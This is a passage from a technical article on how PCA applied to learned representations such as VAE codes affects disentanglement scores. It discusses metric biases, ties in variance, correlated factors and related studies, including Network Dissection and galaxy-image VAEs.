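The number of dimensions also biases MED. When an axis is independent of a factor, counting bins still gives a small positive estimate of their mutual information, about (a − 1)(b − 1) / 2n nats, where a is the number of factor values, b the number of bins and n the number of images. For the 32 positions in dSprites, with 20 bins and 10,000 images, this is about 0.03 nats. A thousand independent axes would together appear to have about 30 nats of information about position, while the axis that encodes position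 can have at most 3.5, the factor's entropy. Removing the independent axes would raise MED without improving any of the remaining ones. InfoM can be even more biased, because it weights every axis equally unless the software first excludes inactive ones.

The bins for each axis span only that axis's own range, so a component with almost no variance counts as much as any other. Even rounding errors in a component that should be constant can fill all 20 bins.

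MCC also depends on the number of candidates. *Who Guards the Guardians?* derives an approximate floor for a representation that is pure noise:

MCC ≈ √(2 log D / n).

With 500 images, the floor is about 0.17 for 1000 axes and 0.10 for ten, so cutting the axes lowers MCC slightly even when they contain only noise. In simulations with very small samples, the floor was far higher than the formula predicts, and pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many axes as samples. According to the paper's checklist, MCC is unreliable once D/n exceeds 0.1. This rule looks too strict for large samples, since 1000 axes and 10,000 images give a floor of only 0.04.

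Linear R² is inflated when we fit and test the readout on the same images. With n images, D axes of pure noise will explain about D/n of a factor's variance, or 10% for 1000 axes and 10,000 images. Testing on separate images removes this inflation. In the 2026 simulations, R² on held-out data stayed near zero for random representations of every size. The same precaution applies to InfoE, which also relies on a fitted predictor.

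### Missing factors

Truncation can remove a factor altogether without lowering a disentanglement score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that omitting factors need not lower DCI when the factors are independent and the representation holds each remaining one on a single axis.

1. For a factor that is present, the predictor places all the importance on a single axis.
2. For a missing factor, no axis helps with the prediction, so its importances are all zero.
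3. Each axis therefore has importance for exactly one factor, and every dᵢ equals 1.
4. The missing factors add nothing to the weights, so the weighted average is also 1.

The same holds for DCI completeness. Only informativeness falls, because it measures the prediction error for every factor. In the paper's overview figure, DCI disentanglement stays at its maximum even after nine of ten factors are gone.

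However, the caption of another figure in the paper describes DCI disentanglement as declining steadily as factors disappear. Step 2 may explain the difference. The tree models in scikit-learn, a widely used library, rescale the importances for each factor to add up to one. A missing factor's importances therefore also add up to one, but they come from chance patterns and are spread over all the axes. MED's formula rescales in the same way. If four of five factors have an axis each and the fifth is missing, an even spread lowers the score from 1 to 0.69, which looks like mixing even though the four axes are no more mixed than before.

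MCC is similarly ambiguous when there are fewer axes than factors, because some software averages only over the pairs it can form. In the 2026 simulations, MCC computed this way stayed at 1.0 even when only one axis was left. Dividing by the full number of factors, as in the formula above, would prevent this.

Another error is that correlated factors can inflate MCC. Suppose one axis is v₁ + 0.5v₂, another is 0.5v₁ + v₂, and the factors have equal variance. MCC is 0.89 if the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the axes mix them in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by using datasets such as dSprites, whose factors are uncorrelated.

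### Reading the scores together

A before-and-after comparison needs at least one score for alignment and one for the information that remains. DCI disentanglement, MED and InfoM are suitable for measuring alignment, and Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice. Linear R² on held-out images is suitable for measuring the remaining information. MIG is a useful third score because it can reveal merged copies, but it should never be used alone. MCC works well when the sample is large and the representation has as many axes as factors both before and after PCA. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are poor choices because both can be high for axes that mix factors.

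If the scores cover the same number of axes before and after, or the difference in number has little effect, their joint pattern suggests what PCA has done:

| DCI disentanglement, MED or InfoM | Linear R² | MIG | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | PCA merged duplicate axes |
| Falls | Unchanged | Falls | PCA mixed separate factors |
| Rises | Unchanged | Rises | PCA separated a linear mixture |
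| Unchanged or falls | Falls | Varies | Truncation removed information about a factor |

Scoring all D components before truncating keeps the number of axes equal. *Who Guards the Guardians?* also recommends scoring a random representation with the same numbers of axes, factors and samples. For PCA with truncation, this means two random baselines, one with D axes and one with only as many axes as are kept.

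R² should also be reported separately for each factor, as Carbonneau and colleagues advise for disentanglement scores in general. With five factors, an average of 0.8 could mean that a linear readout recovers every factor fairly well, or that it recovers four perfectly and the fifth not at all.

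## When does PCA mix factors that lay on separate axes?

PCA can mix factors that each had their own axis if the axes have nearly equal variances, if the factors are correlated, or if other axes in the representation blend the factors. None of these affects a linear readout if all components are kept.

### Nearly equal variances

If two uncorrelated axes have exactly the same variance, chance determines the principal directions PCA finds for them. Anderson proved in 1963 that, for Gaussian data, the sample directions among axes with equal variance approach a uniformly random rotation as the sample grows, so more data does not help PCA recover the original axes. Rabenoro and Pennec (2022) restate this result in *A geometric framework for asymptotic inference of principal subspaces in PCA*.

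PCA mixes factors slightly more when they are spread evenly over a range, as they usually are in test datasets, than when they are Gaussian. The sample variances of evenly spread factors fluctuate less, but the covariance between two of them fluctuates just as much. In the earlier formula tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b), the denominator therefore tends to be smaller and the angle closer to 45 degrees. We calculate that the median turn away from the nearest axis is about 29 degrees, compared with 22.5 for Gaussian factors.

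If the variances differ, the error does shrink with the sample size n. Anderson's formula for its standard deviation, in radians, is

√(λ₁λ₂) / (√n × |λ₁ − λ₂|),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the true variances. This agrees with the formula for tan 2θ. The chance covariance c has a standard deviation of √(λ₁λ₂/n), and for small angles θ is about c / (λ₁ − λ₂).

With variances of 0.99 and 0.95 and a sample of 10,000 inputs, the typical error is √(0.99 × 0.95) / (100 × 0.04) = 0.242 radians, or about 14 degrees. After a turn of that size, each score gets about 94% of its variance from one factor and 6% from the other. The turn is larger in roughly a third of samples.

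| True variances | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.2° | 0.4° | 0.1° |
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 5.9° | 1.9° | 0.6° |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | nearly random | 14° | 4.4° |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | nearly random | nearly random | 20° |

In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) propose a rule for when to treat two sample variances as equal. They compare a model with two separate variances to one with a shared variance, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, the rule treats the variances as equal if the smaller is less than 21% below the larger. With 10,000 samples, this threshold falls to about 8%. Variances of 0.99 and 0.95 are 4% apart, so they would count as equal until the sample reached about 51,000.

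North and colleagues' older rule of thumb from climate research is more lenient. Its threshold is 8.6% for 1,000 samples and should shrink to just under 3% for 10,000, so with 10,000 it would treat 0.99 and 0.95 as distinct. The two rules disagree partly because neither is based on how much mixing is acceptable. For disentanglement, the expected angle is more useful than either threshold.

Szwagier and Pennec also tested PCA on synthetic images made from nine known patterns, some of which had equal variances because of the symmetry of the square. With 500 images, the fifth and sixth components were blends of two true patterns, as were the seventh and eighth. All but one of the classical real datasets they checked had at least one pair of neighbouring variances closer together than their threshold, sometimes among the leading components.

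*Testing for Principal Component Directions under Weak Identifiability* (Paindaveine, Remy and Verdebout, 2017) shows that the usual likelihood ratio test of whether the first principal direction equals a given vector rejects true hypotheses far too often when the two largest variances are nearly equal. A researcher who used this test to compare the first direction with an axis could mistake sampling error for a real difference. The paper recommends another test, which keeps its nominal error rate.

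A single pair of factors tied in variance can noticeably lower a disentanglement score. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found low MIG scores for β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder that penalises dependence between its axes, even when only two variables were not aligned with those axes.

Ties may also explain a result in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025). Saha and colleagues scored models along directions they found with PCA and factor labels. For each factor, they fixed its value, varied the other factors, ran PCA on the resulting codes and took the direction with the least variance. Most models scored higher on these directions than on their own axes. But for β-TCVAE on dSprites, the average MIG fell from 0.20 to 0.18 and the FactorVAE score from 75.6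 to 69.1. The standard deviation of the FactorVAE score across ten training runs rose from 3.5 to 15.1, so the average drop is uncertain.

The models had six axes, but only five factors vary in dSprites. An unused axis and the axis of a factor held fixed both have almost no variance, so the direction of least variance could be any mix of the two. We suggest this explanation, but the paper does not test it.

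### Why variational autoencoders are exposed to ties

For each image, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² on every axis. The variance expresses how uncertain the code is, and researchers usually take the means as the representation. Besides the reconstruction error, training minimises a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard Gaussian, which for one image and one axis equals

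½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

In *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*, Asperti and Trentin (2020) describe what they call the variance law. On each axis, the variance of the means plus the average of σ² should equal one.

If we multiply μ and σ on one axis by a constant s, and the decoder divides by s before rebuilding the image, the reconstruction does not change. The part of the average penalty that depends on s is ½(s²T − log s²), where T is the average of μ² plus the average of σ² before rescaling. This is smallest when s² = 1/T. After successful training, no rescaling can lower the penalty, so the minimum must be at s = 1, and T must equal one. This holds for each axis separately, whatever weight the penalty has.

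An axis that encodes a factor precisely has a small σ², so its means have a variance just below one. For example, average σ² values of 0.01 and 0.05 give variances of 0.99 and 0.95. Even a tenfold difference in average σ², between 0.001 and 0.01, leaves the variances less than 1% apart. Axes that encode nothing have σ² near one and means that barely vary. PCA can therefore easily separate used axes from unused ones, but it may mix the precise axes with each other.

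Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are likely to have about the same variance in the representation. Each has 32 values and shifts the shape in the same way, so we expect an encoder to represent both about equally precisely. PCA is less likely to mix them with a factor that the encoder represents less precisely. A factor with an uncertainty of 0.30 would have a variance of 0.70, and the table above gives an error of only about 2 degrees relative to an axis with variance 0.95.

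Trained networks follow the law only approximately. Asperti and Trentin measured a total of 0.957, rather than one, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at the end of training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the totals ranged from 0.62 to 1.02 across architectures and training lengths. If the totals also differ between the axes of a single network, those differences could separate variances that would otherwise tie, so the measured variances of the means are a better guide than the law.

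Newer training methods may make ties more common. Many current autoencoders add a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of another network, or an adversarial loss, which uses a network trained to spot reconstructions. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) varied the weight on these losses while holding the total encoded information constant. The more weight the losses had, the more evenly the uncertainty was spread over the axes. By the variance law, more even uncertainties should bring the variances of the means closer together. But the paper does not examine PCA, and it measures evenness on a logarithmic scale, which makes differences between very precise axes look large even though they hardly affect the variance of the means.

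### Correlated factors

If larger discs in a dataset tend to be redder, an encoder can still put size on one axis and colour on another, but those axes will be correlated. PCA's scores are uncorrelated, so they cannot match those axes. Unlike the chance correlations above, this correlation between size and colour does not shrink as the sample grows.

The size of the effect depends on the variances. Let the correlation between the two axes be 0.1.

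- If both variances are 1, the covariance c is 0.1 and a − b is zero. The principal directions lie at exactly 45 degrees to the axes, so the scores are proportional to the sum and difference of the factors. The first score has a correlation of 0.74 with each factor.
- If the variances are 4 and 1, c is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. Then tan 2θ = 0.4/3, which gives an angle of about 4 degrees. The second score still has a correlation of 0.99 with the weaker factor.

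Rescaling the axes to variance one before PCA would turn the second case into the first and raise the angle from 4 to 45 degrees.

More factors make the mixing worse. If five factors have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the first component is proportional to the sum of all five and has variance 1.4. The other four components all have variance 0.9, so their directions are not unique within the subspace they span, and none of the five components isolates a single factor.

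Axes can also be correlated when the factors are not, because a trained encoder seldom separates factors perfectly. If slight leakage between axes with variances 0.99 and 0.95 produces a correlation of 0.02, the principal directions turn by about 22 degrees. That is more than the typical sampling error for 10,000 inputs, and collecting more would not reduce it. The turn is this large because the variances are nearly equal. With variances of 4 and 1, the same correlation would turn the directions by less than 1 degree.

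### Clean axes beside mixed ones

A representation can have a separate axis for each factor and also have axes that mix them. The smallest example is z = (v₁, v₂, v₁ + v₂) with uncorrelated factors. The first factor moves z in the direction (1, 0, 1) and the second in the direction (0, 1, 1). These directions meet at 60 degrees, so PCA cannot separate the factors, even though the first two axes of z already do.

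If both factors have variance 1, the covariance matrix of z has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Its eigenvectors are easy to check by hand:

| Principal direction, before scaling to unit length | Variance | Component score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 1.22(v₁ + v₂) |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.71(v₁ − v₂) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Keeping two components loses no information, but each of them mixes the factors equally.

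With factor variances of 4 and 1, PCA mixes the factors less. The matrix BᵀB from the earlier derivation has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2), so tan 2θ = 4/6 and θ is about 17 degrees. The first component gets 92% of its variance from the first factor and 8% from the second, and the second component has the reverse shares.

Keeping the first two axes of z would have preserved perfect disentanglement, but choosing them requires factor labels or some other way to tell which axes encode a single factor. Variance would be a bad criterion because the mixed axis has the largest variance in both versions of the example.

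How much PCA mixes the factors depends on the number of clean and mixed axes. Suppose the variances are again 4 and 1, and each factor has ten clean axes alongside a single mixed axis. The first component then gets less than 0.5% of its variance from the second factor. With one clean axis per factor and ten copies of the mixed axis, that share rises to 18%. If the variances are equal, however, a single mixed axis places the principal directions at 45 degrees, regardless of how many clean axes each factor has.

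The effects of mixed axes can also cancel out. If we add a fourth axis, v₁ − v₂, to the example, the factor directions become (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). These are orthogonal, so PCA separates the factors if their variances differ. The number of mixed axes is therefore not enough to predict whether PCA will mix the factors. This matters for networks such as BYOL, whose representations combine clean and entangled axes.

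### Random rotations of trained networks

The best-known experiment on losing axis alignment used random rotations, not PCA. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether the individual units of an image classifier are more meaningful than arbitrary weighted sums of units. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of scene.

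They tested the units on images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they selected the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between these regions and the regions labelled with that concept was more than 4% of their combined area. The final score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

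Bau and colleagues then multiplied the 256 activations by a random rotation matrix and repeated the count. The number of unique concept detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew steadily with the amount of rotation. Classification stayed the same by construction, since the next layer can undo the rotation.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested whether a network could also learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, reaching 51.9% accuracy without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

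Crosley and Goo, in student slides on *Network Dissection*, objected that the result depends on the particular rotation. For example, a quarter turn between two axes would not change the number of detectors. They wanted repeated tests, with means and standard deviations. The objection is right in principle, because one random rotation is a single sample, but with 256 units a random rotation is extremely unlikely to be close to a signed permutation. The largest weight in a randomly rotated axis is typically about 0.19, so no single unit dominates it. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found fewer detectors in both.

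A more important limitation is that the experiment uses a random rotation instead of PCA. A random rotation blends all the units regardless of the data, while PCA's rotation depends on the covariance matrix and is random only among components with equal variance. The experiment therefore shows that a network can lose alignment without losing accuracy, but not how much alignment PCA would destroy.

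Crosley and Goo used a method closer to PCA. They standardised the activations, selected those for a single concept and examined the weights in the leading principal direction. One unit stood out clearly for birds, but none did for trains. Two concepts are too few to support a general conclusion.

Later studies compared networks with each other instead of with labelled concepts. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that image networks trained from different random starting points match better on their original axes than on rotated ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found the same in language models, but the difference was small. The researchers matched each axis of one model with the most strongly correlated axis of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the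 original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation.

The difference had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and de Varda and colleagues found similar declines when they compared the axes with brain recordings and linguistic features. But a rotation optimised for the comparison matched better than the original axes did. The axes of these models are therefore only slightly better than random ones by this measure, so PCA has little alignment to destroy.

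### PCA gives the same scores for any rotation of the axes

*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) uses simulations to compare PCA with a method that is sensitive to the original axes. Marvi and colleagues generated three-dimensional data from sparse hidden components and made a rotated copy. They extracted two components from each version, once with PCA and once with Bayesian non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the data as sums of sparse, non-negative parts. After they corrected for the rotation, the PCA components were the same in both versions, but the sparse components differed.

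PCA gives identical scores for a representation z and every rotated copy Qz, apart from signs and ties in variance. If S is the covariance matrix of z, then Qz has the covariance matrix QSQᵀ. For every eigenvector u of S, Qu is an eigenvector of QSQᵀ with the same variance. The score of Qz on Qu is (Qu)ᵀ(Qz) = uᵀz, which is also the score of z on u.

The change affected the sparse method because a rotation generally makes sparse components dense. A rotation can also create negative values, which a non-negative factorisation cannot reproduce, so sparsity may not be the only reason for the difference. In another simulation, a similarity measure based on the sparse components fell as Marvi and colleagues rotated the data by larger angles or in more planes. A standard measure based on distances between inputs barely changed.

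These simulations used artificial data that suited the sparse method, so they do not show how well it would work on a trained network. But the algebra for PCA holds for any data, so when PCA preserves alignment, it does not do so by keeping track of the original axes.

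## When does PCA separate factors that were mixed?

Rotating a representation does not change its PCA scores, so PCA can recover rotated factors whenever it would keep them separate if they were aligned with the axes. Other linear mixtures are harder, and whether PCA helps in practice depends on the kind of mixture that training produces.

### One recovery and two failures

Take two uncorrelated factors with variances 4 and 1 in the rotated layout:

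z₁ = 0.71v₁ − 0.71v₂ and z₂ = 0.71v₁ + 0.71v₂.

Each axis has variance 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and their covariance is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The principal directions are the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with variances 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The scores are 0.71(z₁ + z₂) = v₁ and 0.71(z₁ − z₂) = −v₂, so PCA recovers both factors, with the sign of v₂ flipped. An input with factor values 2 and −1 lies at (2.12, 0.71) before PCA and at (2, 1) after. MCC rises from 0.67 to 1, while linear R² is 1 before and after.

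The table compares this case with two that fail.

| Mixture | Covariance matrix, row by row | Component variances | Component scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45°, factor variances 4 and 1 | (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) | 4 and 1 | v₁ and −v₂ |
| Rotated by 45°, factor variances 1 and 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | any rotation of v₁ and v₂ |
| Factor directions 45° apart, factor variances 1 and 1 | (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 1.71 and 0.29 | 0.92(v₁ + v₂) and 0.38(v₁ − v₂) |

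When the factors have equal variances and are mixed by a rotation, the covariance matrix is the identity whatever the angle, so PCA cannot recover the rotation. The data still contain information about it. If the factors are evenly spread, for example, a plot of the points shows a square standing on its corner. Only a method that uses more than the covariance, such as ICA, can use this information to recover the rotation.

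In the oblique case, the factor directions are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so z₁ = v₁ + 0.71v₂ and z₂ = 0.71v₂. The first principal direction lies midway between them, and both principal components mix the factors evenly. PCA makes the representation less disentangled here, because z₂ originally depended on v₂ alone.

Unequal variances reduce the mixing in the oblique case but do not remove it. With variances 4 and 1, the first component gets 14% of its variance from the weaker factor. With variances 100 and 1, that share falls to 0.5%. PCA can therefore nearly separate oblique factors when one has much more variance than the other.

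### Why a variational autoencoder favours orthogonal directions

The algebra doesn't guarantee that a trained model has orthogonal factor directions. For variational autoencoders (VAEs), however, Rolínek and colleagues found that the noise added to the codes gives a reason to expect a related kind of orthogonality.

They start from a puzzle. A decoder can undo any rotation of the codes, as in their face example. Rolínek and colleagues prove that such a rotation does not change the idealised training objectives either, so VAEs should have no preference for aligned axes. But in practice the encoder outputs a separate noise variance σⱼ² for each axis j and cannot make the noise on different axes correlated. This restriction, which people probably adopted for convenience, is called diagonal noise, and it makes some rotations cheaper than others:

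1. Approximate the decoder near a given code by its Jacobian J. Column cⱼ of J shows how the image changes when axis j rises slightly.
2. Adding noise ε to the code changes the image by about Jε. The average squared size of this error is the sum of |cⱼ|²σⱼ² over all axes.
3. Training also penalises precise codes. For the axes in use, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through the sum of −½ log σⱼ². Holding the penalty constant therefore fixes the product of the σⱼ.
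4. For a fixed product, the error is smallest when |cⱼ|²σⱼ² is the same for every axis. Axes that affect the image less get more noise. With d axes, the smallest error is d times the d-th root of the product of all the |cⱼ|²σⱼ².
5. Only the product of the column lengths |cⱼ| can still change. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The product of a box's edge lengths is never less than its volume, and equals it only if the edges are at right angles. The error is therefore smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

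Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, so the smallest error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5 times the product of the two noise levels. Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the noise-free outputs unchanged, but the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4 times that product. The original columns are not quite perpendicular. We calculate that rotating the original code by about 5 degrees would make them perpendicular and lower the multiple from 24.5 to 23.2.

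Their theorem covers a simplified problem in which the noise-free reconstruction and the total penalty stay fixed while the code can rotate freely around each image. Every minimum of that problem has orthogonal columns at every image. Real training changes all of these at once by adjusting the network's weights, so the theorem describes a tendency in training but does not guarantee that the trained network will have orthogonal columns.

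Orthogonal decoder columns match the factors only if the factors change the image in orthogonal ways and with different strengths. For example, moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it (*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, 2019).

### How well the mechanism works in trained networks

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE, which weights the penalty by β, and a version of it whose noise could be correlated across axes. They measured disentanglement with a score similar to MIG, based on nearest-neighbour predictors. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal. This measure is 0 for perfectly orthogonal columns and was 1.86 for a random decoder on dSprites.

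| Model | Disentanglement, dSprites | Distance from orthogonality, dSprites | Disentanglement, linear toy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 | not reported |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.71 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage, which is good evidence that diagonal noise matters. But even the β-VAE was far from orthogonal on dSprites, and its disentanglement score had a standard deviation of 0.15.

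For their toy data, Rolínek and colleagues took points in a square, stretched them and placed them in three dimensions. When both factors had the same scale, the tie problem recurred. Four training runs produced four differently rotated squares, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51. The score rose to 0.76 when one factor had 1.2 times the scale of the other, and to 0.98 at 1.5 times.

The β-VAE's result at 1.2 is surprisingly poor. The variances differ by a factor of 1.44, and with the 50,000 points of the original toy dataset, PCA would typically find the right directions to within one degree. Training evidently pushes the β-VAE only weakly towards the right rotation, while PCA solves for its directions exactly.

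### Linear autoencoders

Work on linear autoencoders suggests why. Without a penalty, a linear autoencoder finds the principal subspace but not the principal directions. Even penalties that single out the directions, several of which Bao and colleagues compare, take effect slowly.

Kunin and colleagues proved that an equal penalty on all squared weights leaves the code free to rotate, although a singular value decomposition of the trained decoder recovers the principal directions. Giving each axis a different penalty removes this freedom, because the directions of largest variance end up on the axes with the lightest penalties. Nested dropout also removes it by cutting off the code after a randomly chosen axis during training, so the earlier axes have to carry the most important information.

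Both methods have a loss surface like a circular valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Training quickly drops into the valley, which corresponds to the right subspace, and then creeps along the floor towards the right rotation. Bao and colleagues quantify this with the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. For a version of nested dropout without randomness, with k axes, it is at least

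8λ₁(k − 1)² / (λ₁ − λₖ),

where λ₁ and λₖ are the largest and smallest variances among the k components. With 20 axes, this is always more than 2,800. On artificial data with 1,000 input dimensions, both methods failed to get reasonably close to the principal directions within 50,000 passes through the data when the code was large. An update rule that explicitly rotates the code was much faster, so the problem lies in ordinary gradient descent.

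A linear VAE with diagonal noise also singles out the principal directions. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives a short argument based on probabilistic PCA, which leaves a rotation R undetermined. The best noise covariance for the code is

τ²RᵀΛ⁻¹R,

where τ² is the variance of the noise in the data and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the leading component variances. If those variances differ, this matrix is diagonal only when R is a signed permutation. A VAE restricted to diagonal noise therefore does best with aligned axes. These axes match the principal components of the data, however, and those need not be the factors.

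### Local and global variance

A non-linear VAE may align its axes differently from a linear one. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) show this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* with a two-dimensional cloud of points made of many small clusters. The cloud as a whole varies most in one direction, but the clusters have their own orientation. A linear VAE aligned its axes with the overall cloud, almost exactly as PCA did, while a non-linear VAE aligned them with the clusters.

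The noise in a VAE moves each code only a short distance, so the decoder's local behaviour determines which rotation has the lowest loss. PCA uses one covariance matrix for the whole dataset. A small change to the images could therefore alter the local directions and disrupt a VAE's axes while leaving the overall variance almost the same.

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether VAEs disentangle dSprites and Shapes3D only because the factors in these datasets happen to match the local directions of variance.

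1. They trained a β-VAE repeatedly on the original images and selected the runs with the most and the least disentangled codes.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based on its factor values. The pattern had to make the images easier to rebuild from the entangled codes and harder to rebuild from the disentangled ones. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 for dSprites or 0.175 for Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1.
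3. They altered every image in this way and trained new models on the result, with ten random seeds for each type of model.

The factors and their values stayed the same. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues also trained models on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. The average MIG scores were:

| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
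|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, all four VAE methods lost more than half their score on the altered images and none of it on the noisy ones. PCL, a contrastive method that is not a VAE, did about as well as before, so the factors were still recoverable. PCL has the advantage of learning from the order of images in a sequence, but SlowVAE also uses sequences, and its score still fell sharply.

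The evidence from dSprites is weaker because random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the targeted patterns did. The strength of the evidence also depends on which score is used. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the altered images, but it also fell to 0.56 on the noisy ones.

Retuning the models did not solve the problem. A stronger penalty brought some recovery, but only when it left the models with fewer active axes than factors.

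We think the oblique example explains why such faint patterns had so much effect. The network that generates the patterns first compresses all the factor values into a single number. Changing any factor can therefore shift the same pattern, which gives the factors a shared direction in pixel space. Even if their effects were orthogonal on the original images, they generally would not be on the altered ones. Zietlow and colleagues do not measure these angles, so this is a guess.

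### Later theory

The 2019 argument relies on approximations. Allen replaces them with an exact condition for the best noise covariance Σ at an image x:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βτ²) × average of [JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, H contains its second derivatives, and the average is over the noisy codes z for that image. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. But diagonal noise only favours a diagonal average of the whole bracketed expression, so the columns need not be orthogonal at every code.

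Allen also shows that the columns must meet a second condition besides being orthogonal: the length of each column must depend only on its own axis. Polar coordinates violate this condition. If a code gives a ball's distance r from the centre of a field and its angle, the two columns are orthogonal, but the angle column has length r, which is the coordinate of the other axis. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to Allen's definition of disentanglement, under which the distribution of the decoder's outputs splits into independent parts, each controlled by one axis. In the linear Gaussian case, principal components satisfy this definition whether or not they match the true factors.

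In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) define factors as variables that change the data in locally orthogonal directions, and call this assumption a "local, nonlinear analogue of PCA". They prove that, under a further technical condition, the factors can be recovered up to order and a separate transformation of each. The factors may be statistically dependent, but every combination of their values must be possible. For a ball on a rectangular field, this requirement favours x and y coordinates over distance and angle, because some combinations of distance and angle lie outside the field.

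The theorem helps only if the factors people care about have orthogonal effects. The altered datasets are a reason not to assume this, since Zietlow and colleagues kept the same factors and changed only how they appeared in the pixels.

Allen's *Disentangling Disentanglement* lists as an open question why VAEs do not disentangle more reliably if their training favours it. The results above suggest three partial answers: some factors affect the image about equally strongly, training finds rotations slowly, and diagonal noise enforces orthogonality only on average.

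### PCA after training is a different operation

All these results concern PCA-like behaviour during training, which acts through the decoder and depends on how strongly each axis affects the image. PCA applied after training uses only the covariance matrix of the codes, which contains little information about those effects. The variance law implies that every precise axis of a VAE has a variance near one, however many pixels it affects.

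If a VAE's code is rotated because two factors affect the image equally strongly, we expect them to have equal variances in the code, so PCA cannot recover them either. This probably applies to Hristov's rotated squares, where the factors were horizontal and vertical position. It could explain both why the squares were rotated and why an extra PCA step would not reliably turn them upright.

PCA is more likely to separate the factors if they differ in strength but training stopped before reaching the right rotation. The axes may then still be correlated, and PCA could use that correlation to find the rotation.

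Some entangled VAE codes mix factors nonlinearly. In the Shapes3D runs that mixed wall colour with orientation, Zietlow and colleagues found that two axes together encoded colour as an angle and orientation as the distance from the centre, so no rotation of the axes can separate the two factors.

### PCA on galaxy images

Howie, Cheng and Baugh (2025), in *Deciphering galaxy images using machine vision*, applied PCA to the codes of a VAE and concluded that PCA significantly reduced entanglement. They trained a 35-axis VAE 25 times, using 8,684 images based on 3,548 simulated galaxies. Between 10 and 12 principal components were enough to keep 99.9% of the variance in the codes.

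They then compared the axes with standard measurements of galaxy structure, such as size and the Sérsic index, which describes how strongly a galaxy's light is concentrated at its centre. They counted an axis as related to a measurement if the distance correlation between the two, which also detects non-linear relationships, was at least 0.3. We added the percentages, using the typical figure of 11 components.

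| Measurement | Related axes before PCA | Related components after PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Size (half-light radius) | 14.5 of 35 (41%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Sérsic index | 6 of 35 (17%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

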